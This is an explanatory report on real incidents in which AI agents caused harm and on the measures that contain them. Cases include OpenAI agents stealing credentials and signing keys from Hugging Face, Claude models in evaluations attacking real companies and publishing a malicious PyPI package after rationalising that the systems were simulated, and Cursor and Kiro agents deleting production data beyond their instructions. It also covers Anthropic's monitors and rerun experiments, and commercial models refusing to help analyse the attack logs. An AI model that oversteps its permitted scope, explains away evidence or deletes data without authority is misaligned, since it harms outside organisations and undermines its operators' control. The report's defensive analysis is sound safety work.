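Credentials that the agents had already copied would still work after the flaws were closed, so Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens.

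The precaution made sense because the first list of stolen credentials was likely to be incomplete. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding later revealed. Suppose the affected machines held 400 credentials and the agents took 100 of them. A plain search would find 25, and replacing only those would leave 75 stolen credentials usable. Replacing all 400 would disable every stolen credential, but it would also interrupt services that used the other 300. Most companies would accept those interruptions if even one of the 75 gave administrator access.

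Replacing every credential may not be enough if the key that signs new ones isn't replaced too. The agents had obtained a signing key at Hugging Face and another from OpenAI's registry.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines instead of trying to clean them. Rebuilding removes an intruder's changes even if nobody has found them, if the copy used for the rebuild is clean. It is also a lot of work. Mexico Business News reports that about a third of the company's infrastructure needed rebuilding.

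The agents had also gained the ability to change source code, which could have spread the attack to everyone who installs the company's software. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. All the digests matched, and a review of the code found no unauthorised changes. Comparing digests can reveal that a file has changed even when nobody knows who changed it or how.

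The damage was limited partly because the agents themselves were cautious. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Less cautious agents with the same access could have destroyed a good deal before July 13.

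### Reconstructing the attack with a model that would cooperate

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had touched. Much of the record came from a sandbox outside the company that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while fighting the intrusion, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

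Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says this did in hours what would normally take days. It also kept the attack data, and any credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It doesn't want providers to drop their safeguards.

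The records were hard to interpret even with a cooperative model. SANS, a security training organisation, describes events mixed with the agents' musings and with benchmark code that looked like real malware. It recommends rebuilding from copies known to be clean rather than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. A mistake in the reconstruction would have mattered little for a machine that Hugging Face had already rebuilt, but it could have mattered a great deal for a credential missing from the list. This is another reason to replace credentials beyond those listed.

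### Knowing the entry point but not the attacker

By July 16, Hugging Face knew how the intruders had got in and had blocked that route. It still didn't know who was running the agents, what they wanted, or which model they used. The company thought the model could be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without safeguards. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

By July 27, Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. OpenAI's outside investigators later disputed this motive, but none of Hugging Face's repairs depended on the motive.

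Not knowing who the attacker was did matter for people outside Hugging Face. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems but couldn't switch them off, and OpenAI's tests kept running until July 19. According to Forlini, the agents had also broken into accounts on four public services. OpenAI could warn the account owners only after it learned what its agents had done.

### Anthropic stops its tests before confirming a break-in

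OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the check on July 23 and found signs that Claude, its family of models, might have reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, before it had confirmed any break-in. The next day it identified three incidents, and on July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner whose test environments were involved.

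Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a break-in. A fourth incident came to light in August. In every case Claude was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information.

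| Model | Runs | What the agent did | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security firm's database | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its assigned target, then broke into unrelated systems while looking for it | July |
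| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |

The six runs don't give a failure rate, because many of the 141,006 may never have had a working internet connection.

Stopping the tests was quick, but it couldn't undo break-ins that had already happened. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. So for months, nobody had reason to replace any credentials the agents had taken.

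### Separate agents with the same open connection

Anthropic found no contact between its agents, unlike in OpenAI's incident, where agents passed tips to one another. In each of Anthropic's seven runs, one agent worked alone, and the agents failed separately under the same conditions. Irregular had built all the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them open to the internet. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

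The four Opus 4.7 runs are the best evidence of a common cause. All four attacked the same company even though nothing passed between them. This happened because each agent had the same fictional target and the same open connection. The incidents were months apart, so they wouldn't meet the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strict definition of common-cause failure, but they fit the broader definition.

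Quarantining one of these agents would therefore have achieved little, but closing the internet connection would have protected outside systems from every run in that environment. On July 23, Anthropic didn't yet know which environments were affected, so it made sense to stop all the cybersecurity tests.

### The package that reached 15 outside systems

One run did spread harm through a shared resource, although no other Claude agent was involved. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software comes, for the exercise's fictional company to install. Instead, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

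Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package. The agent, which until then had no indication that the firm existed, used them to enter the firm's live database.

PyPI's security systems removed the package, which didn't require knowing that an AI agent had published it or why. The removal prevented further downloads from the index, but it didn't undo the leak of credentials or stop the agent, which was preparing a second malicious package when its session ran out of time.

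The package could easily have reached more systems. Its name was new to PyPI, so ordinary programmers had little reason to install it. A malicious update to a popular package could reach far more machines in an hour. A failure in an agent with access to a public index can therefore affect anyone who installs what the agent publishes, however well it is separated from other agents.

### The fourth incident and the wider search

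Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

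The wider search is more reassuring than the first because it started from signs of access, not signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's investigators found most of their missing transcripts the same way, by looking for every agent that had accessed the message board. But the second stage of the wider search still relied on Claude to judge other Claude models. It found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show how often such a review would miss one.

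### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By this account, the models had mostly followed their instructions, and they attacked real systems because the prompt had led them to treat everything they could reach as part of a simulation.

There was already evidence against this. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and kept attacking. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

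Anthropic revised its explanation in September. It still blamed the open connection for letting the models out, but it now gave weight to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which made them discount signs that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic also conceded that it shouldn't have relied on Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

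Much of the evidence came from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with something changed:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each result to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier transcript | The copy judged 79% to come from real systems; the original agent had clearly said so for 1% |
| Add evidence that the systems were real, just before the agent committed to its plan | It said they might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often |
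| State outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never took the original route to publishing the package, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Remind it which systems were in scope, immediately before its next action | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Give the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |

The first comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, since the fresh copies were asked about the subject directly, while the original agent often didn't mention it. In longer reruns, another Claude model also had to simulate the outside systems. The second result is harder to dismiss, because evidence against the mistaken belief should have made the attack less common if that belief had been the main reason for it.

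The reminders matter for containment because they show how long an instruction keeps working. An instruction that stops an agent 90% of the time when first given, but only 40% three turns later, is a weak safeguard in a run of almost 1,900 actions.

Anthropic also had to reconsider its most encouraging case. The internal research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When researchers reran the model from that point in the transcript for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped after more actions, but the original result was at least partly luck. When the instructions let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

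The models' behaviour still lacks a full explanation. Anthropic examined how it trained the models and found no single root cause. In one experiment, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and the model became willing to attack outside systems in simulations. Flawed training tasks are therefore a plausible contributor, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused these incidents. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

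### New limits on the tests

Anthropic changed its tests before it had this explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, it acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By then it had paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks.

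By default, cybersecurity tests now have no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model itself, and someone must check this before each evaluation begins. Partners must also confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts must tell the agent what it may not do, as in "You should not access the internet", because that instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, when a claim such as "You do not have internet access" would be false. Anthropic follows the same rules internally. For tests that need the internet, it will work with partners to determine whether they can reliably stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope.

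A new monitor checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests, Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor, which checks agents' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also relied on the agent's statements about a simulation. This is a good reason to judge an agent's network connections separately from its account of them.

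The pauses interrupted tests that Anthropic uses to assess how dangerous a model might be before release. Most had resumed by August 31, although some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending review.

### What a partial explanation would have left open

Each company could safely take some steps before it knew the full cause. Hugging Face could close the entry point, rebuild machines and replace credentials, because these measures work against any intruder. Anthropic could stop the agents, which Hugging Face couldn't. Both would have left serious gaps if they had acted only on their first explanation.

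| First explanation | Repair it suggests | What that repair alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The intruders entered Hugging Face through its dataset software | Close the flaws | Stolen credentials and altered machines |
| A log search shows which credentials they took | Replace those credentials | Credentials hidden in encoded traffic, and the signing key |
| A test environment was open to the internet by mistake | Close that connection | The same behaviour wherever an agent has internet access |
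| Claude thought it was in a simulation | Write clearer prompts | Agents that explain away evidence or drift from their instructions |
| The newest model stops when its target is real | Rely on newer models | Runs in which it carries on |

The third gap appeared in a real incident. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this time there was no misconfiguration.

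Newer models seem to have a weaker form of the same tendency. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, when Anthropic restarted its tests, it had addressed the open connection more thoroughly than the models' behaviour. If the new barriers fail, an agent may again treat the systems outside them as part of the exercise.

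## Production losses at Amazon and PocketOS, and actions that can be undone

Coding agents also did serious damage at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Both agents used valid credentials. Each caused the damage by deleting something, so the severity depended on what the agent could delete and whether anyone could restore it.

### Two accounts of the Amazon outage

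In mid-December, a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's reply. Amazon also published a rebuttal.

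| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and rebuild a live system | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Part played by AI | AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions | A coincidence; any developer tool or manual action could have done the same |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
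| Extent | 13 hours without a system that customers use | One service, Cost Explorer, in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Second incident | An outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | None that affected AWS |

Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. They disagree about whether the agent's choice counts as a cause, and about whether the broad permissions were a mistake or normal practice. The second disagreement matters more for containment because correcting one role would fix a mistake, but if AWS routinely gave agents their operators' permissions, the next agent would have had the same broad access.

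A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show how likely a person was to do it. An engineer might well have tried a smaller repair first. The denial of a second incident is also narrower than it sounds, because AWS clarified that the event took place "elsewhere within Amazon", as quoted in flyingpenguin's hostile commentary *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*.

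The role that Kiro shared with the engineer gave access to a production environment that everyone using Cost Explorer in that region depended on. The damage went no further, and AWS's computing, storage and database services kept running. Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. Peer review should help whichever account of the incident is right, since a second person can refuse a deletion whether an agent or an engineer proposed it. But it also slows every harmless change, and it only works if the reviewer understands what the change will delete.

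The same argument broke out in March 2026, after a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that their use wasn't the cause. It conceded that its systems had allowed a user error to have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon could limit that impact without settling the argument about AI.

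### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, it lost its production database, the live database of its customers' records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that, it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

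PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But the token worked for every operation in the account, including deleting production volumes, and Railway's system carried out the deletion request without requiring confirmation. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same request deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

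On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The token would have allowed the deletion whether or not that was the real reason.

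### Railway's reply and the recovery

Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that the token had the broadest access Railway offers. Crane had complained that customers couldn't restrict tokens at all. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower kinds existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear.

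He also explained that the deletion took effect at once because the agent used an older programming interface that had no delay. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. By then PocketOS had been without its data for about two days, although Crane says he had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. Most of the delay came from reaching someone who could restore the data.

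Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't specify which copies Railway used for the recovery. Crane was therefore wrong that the recent backups were permanently lost, but he couldn't restore them himself. The off-site copies were useful because PocketOS's token couldn't delete them, though this also meant that PocketOS had to wait for Railway.

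### Why a backup needs its own credential

Whether a backup protects against a deletion depends on how likely it is to survive the event that destroys the original:

P(both lost) = P(data lost) × P(backup lost, given that the data is lost)

Suppose the chance of losing the data in a given year is 1%, and a separate backup turns out to be unusable 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Now suppose one credential can delete both, and 80% of the events that destroy the data also destroy the backup. The chance of losing both rises to 0.8%, or one in 125. Testing the backup more often might lower the 5% but not the 80%, because the credential could still delete both.

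A second backup location helps only if the same token can't delete the files there. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends regularly exporting the database to a separate storage bucket, either at Railway or with another provider. Another provider is safer because an account-wide token could probably reach a bucket at Railway. The upload job still needs a key, and an agent with full access to the account might find it, so the key should allow adding files but not deleting or overwriting them.

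Some providers build this separation into the service. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a vault that stores backups independently of the volume, so customers can restore them after losing the volume. Users with the right permissions can still delete backups from the vault unless the customer turns on another setting that prevents this.

### Delayed deletion

A delay between a deletion request and the deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, whoever made it. Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Replit (2025), which runs a coding agent, keeps deleted databases for seven days. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so either delay would have been long enough. Catching a fault in data that nobody looks at for a month would require a longer delay.

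The delay also has to cover every way of destroying data. According to Railway's guide, wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it, still deletes its backups. In May 2026 a customer who had mistakenly replaced a production volume asked for help in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss*, a thread on Railway's support forum. The reply offered the 48-hour window for a deleted volume but apparently not for a wiped one. Delayed deletion also doesn't help when an agent overwrites a correct value with a wrong one, as with the retailer's carton size, because the agent hasn't requested a deletion.

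### Saving a checkpoint after every step

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. For a coding agent, it has to include both the files and the memory of the running program. If an operator restores only the files, the program may continue with information about files that no longer exist.

Saving all of a program's memory and files usually takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds, which is too slow to do after every action. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed. In the paper's coding tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its files.

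DeltaBox keeps files in layers. To make a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it, so later changes can't alter the earlier files. It also makes a frozen copy of the running program, which shares unchanged memory with the original. To restore a checkpoint, it switches back to the old layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy. It saves a fuller record to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen copy to free memory.

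The researchers tested this with agents that repair software by trying one approach, returning to an earlier state and trying another. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. Each run had about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
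| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copy the original files, then rerun every action | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply, so the 10.8-millisecond save doesn't delay the agent. In replays of 12 runs, saving and restoring added 1–2% to the time that the model and its actions took, compared with 64–86% for E2B. A restore from the disk record took 9.3 milliseconds.

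At this speed, an operator could save a checkpoint after every action. But the experiment measured how fast agents could return to a state their search had already chosen. It didn't test whether anyone could identify the right state after an accident. DeltaBox also covers only the agent's process and the files in its task folder. Sandboxes that save a whole virtual machine are slower but cover more.

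### Holding changes until someone has checked them

Databases have long used transactions, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies this idea to an agent's commands. Its sandbox runs commands on a list of harmless ones and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before running a command that is on neither list, it copies the agent's project folder. If the command reports an error, the sandbox restores the copy. If the command reports success, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

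In tests on a 250 MB Python project, it blocked all 20 destructive commands and undid all 20 failed changes. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. The paper gives this overhead as 14.5%, but the increase between its two times is 39%.

Twenty successes out of 20 is limited evidence, since a system that failed 14% of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. The agent also ran on a very small model (about 26 million parameters), so the tests show little about a capable agent that looks for a way around the list. Lists of forbidden commands tend to have gaps. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a check of 1,709 lists in real use that found 69–99% of them fragile, depending on the kind of gap. Rashidi also notes that researchers rarely compare isolation designs on the same benchmark.

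A bigger problem is that undoing only failed commands would have left the PocketOS deletion in place, because that command succeeded. The sandbox's copy of the project folder also wouldn't have contained the database, which was on Railway. Catching harmful commands that succeed requires a check on their results, such as a limit on how much data one action may delete.

Another option is to hold the changes until a person has seen them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a filesystem that does this for an agent's edits. Railway similarly holds changes that users make through its website or its own agent. In danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a customer reported in May 2026 that this agent had replaced his volume and then told him to look for a backup. Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded",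 so the agent had never applied them and the loss it described had not happened.

Reviewing changes takes time, and people may start approving them without reading them. In a system with several agents, changes awaiting review also have to stay hidden from the other agents. If the retailer's planning agent can read a wrong carton size that nobody has approved yet, the error may spread during the review.

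### Messages, payments and physical actions

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email or a shipped order. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox undoes nothing outside the sandbox. Downloading a package twice does no harm, so an agent can repeat the download after a restore, but undoing a change to a remote database requires the cooperation of whoever runs the database.

Yan suggests pairing each such action with another that reverses its effect. If an agent rents a cloud machine and a later step fails, the system should cancel the rental. The reversal is often only partial. A refund doesn't make up for the days a customer went without the money, and a supplier may charge for cancelling an order. Delaying the action is better when the business can wait, as with the retailer's noon batch of orders.

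Restoring one system can also make its data inconsistent with other systems. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its newer customers had no accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

### Choosing a checkpoint when the start time is unknown

PocketOS knew almost to the second when its data disappeared, so any earlier copy would work. A fault that spreads unnoticed is harder to recover from, because the newest checkpoint may already include it.

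Suppose the retailer saves a copy of its shared memory every midnight and notices the order for 40,000 kettles at 10:00 on Tuesday. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault entered the memory on Tuesday, 30% on Monday, 15% on Sunday and 5% on Saturday. Restoring a copy loses all the work done since that copy was saved. If the copy contains the fault, restoring it also leads to more bad orders, which cost as much as *C* hours of work. These numbers are invented.

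| Copy from midnight at the start of | Hours of work lost | Chance that the copy is clean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 10 | 50% | 10 + 0.5*C* |
| Monday | 34 | 80% | 34 + 0.2*C* |
| Sunday | 58 | 95% | 58 + 0.05*C* |
| Saturday | 82 | 100% | 82 |

Tuesday's copy is the best choice if *C* is below 80 hours, Monday's if it is between 80 and 160, Sunday's if it is between 160 and 480, and Saturday's if it is higher. If the retailer then learns that the bad entry dates from Monday afternoon, Monday's copy is the best choice whenever *C* is above 24 hours. Restoring Saturday's copy would lose 48 more hours of good work than restoring Monday's.

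The retailer can often narrow this down by inspecting the copies before restoring any. If it suspects the carton size, it can check whether Monday's copy has the wrong number, then check an earlier copy if it does or a later one if it doesn't. Halving the range each time takes two checks for four copies and about seven for a hundred. This works if the retailer knows what to look for and if a bad entry stays in the memory.

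If it doesn't know what to look for, it can start the ordering agent from each copy, with simulated tools, and see whether the agent repeats the strange order. One normal order proves little, but fast restores like DeltaBox's would make it practical to run the test many times.

The retailer may not have to replace the live system. Railway can build a second database with the data as it stood at a chosen moment and leave the original running. The retailer could then copy back only the entries it needs, which is closer to the selective containment that Airlock attempts than to a full rollback.

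All of this depends on a clean copy still existing. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If a fault began ten days ago, every daily copy contains it, and the newest clean weekly copy is between 10 and 17 days old. DeltaBox can save memory by discarding checkpoints that the agent's search will never return to, but after an accident, one of those may have been the last clean checkpoint.

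## Cells, shuffle sharding and circuit breakers: isolation borrowed from cloud services

A clean copy may no longer exist by the time someone notices a fault, so it is safer to limit in advance how far a fault can spread. Cloud engineers have long done this, because failures in their systems often spread faster than anyone can explain them. Suppose eight servers run a website, and one customer's request triggers an unknown bug that crashes the server handling it. The customer's software gets no answer and tries again, which crashes a second server, and the retries continue until all eight are down. Spare servers protect the site when one machine breaks on its own, but they don't help here because the same request crashes them too.

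*Shuffle Sharding*, a post on AWS's blog by its engineer Colm MacCárthaigh, describes a "poison request". *AWS Shuffle Sharding* (kkc, 2019) dates the post to 2014. A single poison request can crash a server, so limiting how many requests each customer may send doesn't help. For agents, the equivalent might be a document that sends every agent that reads it into an endless loop, while a coordinator keeps handing the unfinished task to a new agent.

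### Cells and bulkheads

A ship's bulkheads divide the hull into watertight compartments, so that a hole floods only one of them. Cloud engineers use the word for any division that confines a failure to part of a system. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) applies the idea to whole services by running several complete copies, called cells, each with its own servers and database. A router sends each customer's requests to one cell. If a service has ten cells and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected, whatever caused the failure.

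Staff can also install new software one cell at a time. With agents, they could try a new model or new standing instructions in one cell first. If agents then misbehaved only in that cell, the change would be the likely cause.

The retailer could have one set of agents for kitchen goods and another for garden goods, each with its own cache, memory and credentials. The wrong carton size for kettles would then not reach the garden agents. AWS advises dividing a service so that few requests involve more than one cell, because links between cells quickly remove the benefit. If the retailer's planners want to compare sales in the two departments, any file shared for that purpose could carry an error from one set of agents to the other.

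Cells don't protect against faults in something they all depend on. If both departments' agents run on the same model, or install software from one registry as OpenAI's agents did, a fault in that model or registry can affect every cell. The router is also shared, so AWS recommends making it do as little as possible. Cells are expensive to build and run, and AWS doesn't recommend them for every service.

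### Shuffle sharding

MacCárthaigh's method cuts off fewer customers without adding servers. It gives each customer two of the eight servers at random, instead of dividing the servers into four fixed pairs, so customers' pairs may overlap. If one customer's requests crash both of its servers, a customer who shares only one of them can still use their other server. Only customers with the same pair lose service. This works only if customers' software tries the second server when the first fails.

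Eight servers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. The original post gives 56 because it counts each pair twice, once in each order. MacCárthaigh's later article, AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, gives the correct number. With many customers spread evenly over the pairs, a poison request cuts off 1 in 28 of them, compared with 1 in 4 under fixed pairs.

AWS developed shuffle sharding for Route 53, which translates domain names such as amazon.com into network addresses. Attackers often flood such services with fake traffic. Equipment to filter every domain's traffic would have cost AWS tens of millions of dollars and taken months to arrive. AWS instead set up 2,048 virtual name servers and assigned four to each domain. There are about 730 billion ways to choose four servers from 2,048, so every domain can have its own combination. AWS also ensures that no two domains share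 more than two servers, so an attack that overwhelms one domain's four servers leaves every other domain with at least two working servers.

The unique combinations also help AWS find the target of an attack. When four servers are overloaded at once, AWS can identify the one domain that uses all four and move it to separate equipment without knowing who is attacking it or why. MacCárthaigh writes that other customers don't notice such attacks, but he gives no outage figures.

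### Eight caches, with lost service or bad data

Suppose that many agents use eight caches, two each, and one agent writes an entry that crashes both of its caches. With four fixed cells, a quarter of the agents lose both caches and the rest lose neither. With random pairs, the outcome for another agent depends on how its pair overlaps with the crashed one:

- 1 of the 28 possible pairs is the crashed pair, so agents with that pair lose both caches.
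- 12 pairs include one crashed cache, so agents with those pairs can use the other one.
- 15 pairs include neither.

Random pairs therefore cut off only 1 agent in 28, or 3.6%. They have this advantage because the two caches that fail are the pair used by one agent. If two caches fail by chance, such as from unrelated hardware faults, both designs cut off 1 agent in 28 on average. With fixed cells, the two failed caches have a 1 in 7 chance of belonging to the same cell, which cuts off a quarter of the agents, and otherwise no agents are cut off.

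Now suppose the entry contains a wrong carton size but doesn't crash anything. The caches answer normally, so an agent has no reason to switch to its other cache. With random pairs, 13 agents in 28 (46%) have at least one bad cache, compared with 25% in fixed cells.

If each agent picks one of its caches at random for every read, the chance that a read returns the wrong size is 1/28 + 12/28 × 1/2, or one in four. The average is the same with fixed cells. But over many reads, nearly all of the 46% of agents with at least one affected cache will get the wrong size, while under fixed cells, agents outside the affected cell never will.

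The wrong size can also spread further, because an agent that reads it in one cache may copy it into its other cache. If the agents use all 28 pairs, every clean cache shares an agent with a bad one, so one more round of copying can put the wrong size in all eight caches.

| Design | Agents that lose both caches in a crash | Agents with at least one bad cache | Agents that bad data can eventually reach |
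|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed cells | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Random pairs | 3.6% | 46% | 100% |

Random pairs therefore protect better than fixed cells against lost service, but worse against bad data. AWS likewise advises using shuffle sharding only within a cell, and notes that it is harder to apply to components that store data. The retailer could run code on randomly assigned pairs of machines if those machines store nothing between tasks, but it should keep its caches and memory in fixed cells.

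An agent could also read both of its caches and compare them. Until the wrong size spread, 12 agents in 28 would see a mismatch. But the comparison is useful only if the two entries come from separate readings of the supplier's page, and even then the agent wouldn't know which was right.

### Circuit breakers and false alarms

A cell is in place before a failure, while a circuit breaker acts during one. It cuts off requests to a component when some measurement, usually the share of requests that fail, passes a limit. Software engineers generally credit the idea to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker* describes three states:

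- Closed: requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker rejects every request for a set time.
- Half-open: when the time is up, the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the circuit breaker for coding agents that share one account with a model provider. The breaker opens when at least half the requests in a window of 20 have failed. After ten seconds, it allows one trial request.

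A breaker with a small window is more likely to trip needlessly. Suppose 10% of requests fail on an ordinary day, independently of one another. The chance that at least half the requests in a window fail is then about 1 in 140,000 for a window of 20 requests and about 1 in 19 for a window of four.

However, a large window takes longer to fill. Microsoft (2025) points out that a breaker protects a service only when the service gets enough traffic to judge. The retailer's ordering agent may place only a few orders a day, so a breaker that needs 20 orders in an hour would never trip. A limit on the size of each order suits such an agent better.

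False alarms matter less if the breaks are short. In Microsoft's software for .NET, a breaker moves from open to half-open after five seconds by default. A short break is enough for an overloaded server to recover, but it won't correct a bad cache entry.

A breaker that counts errors would also miss the kettle order, because the supplier's system accepted it. An operator can set a breaker to trip on some other visible effect, such as the number of orders per hour or the amount spent.

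### Spending limits and retries

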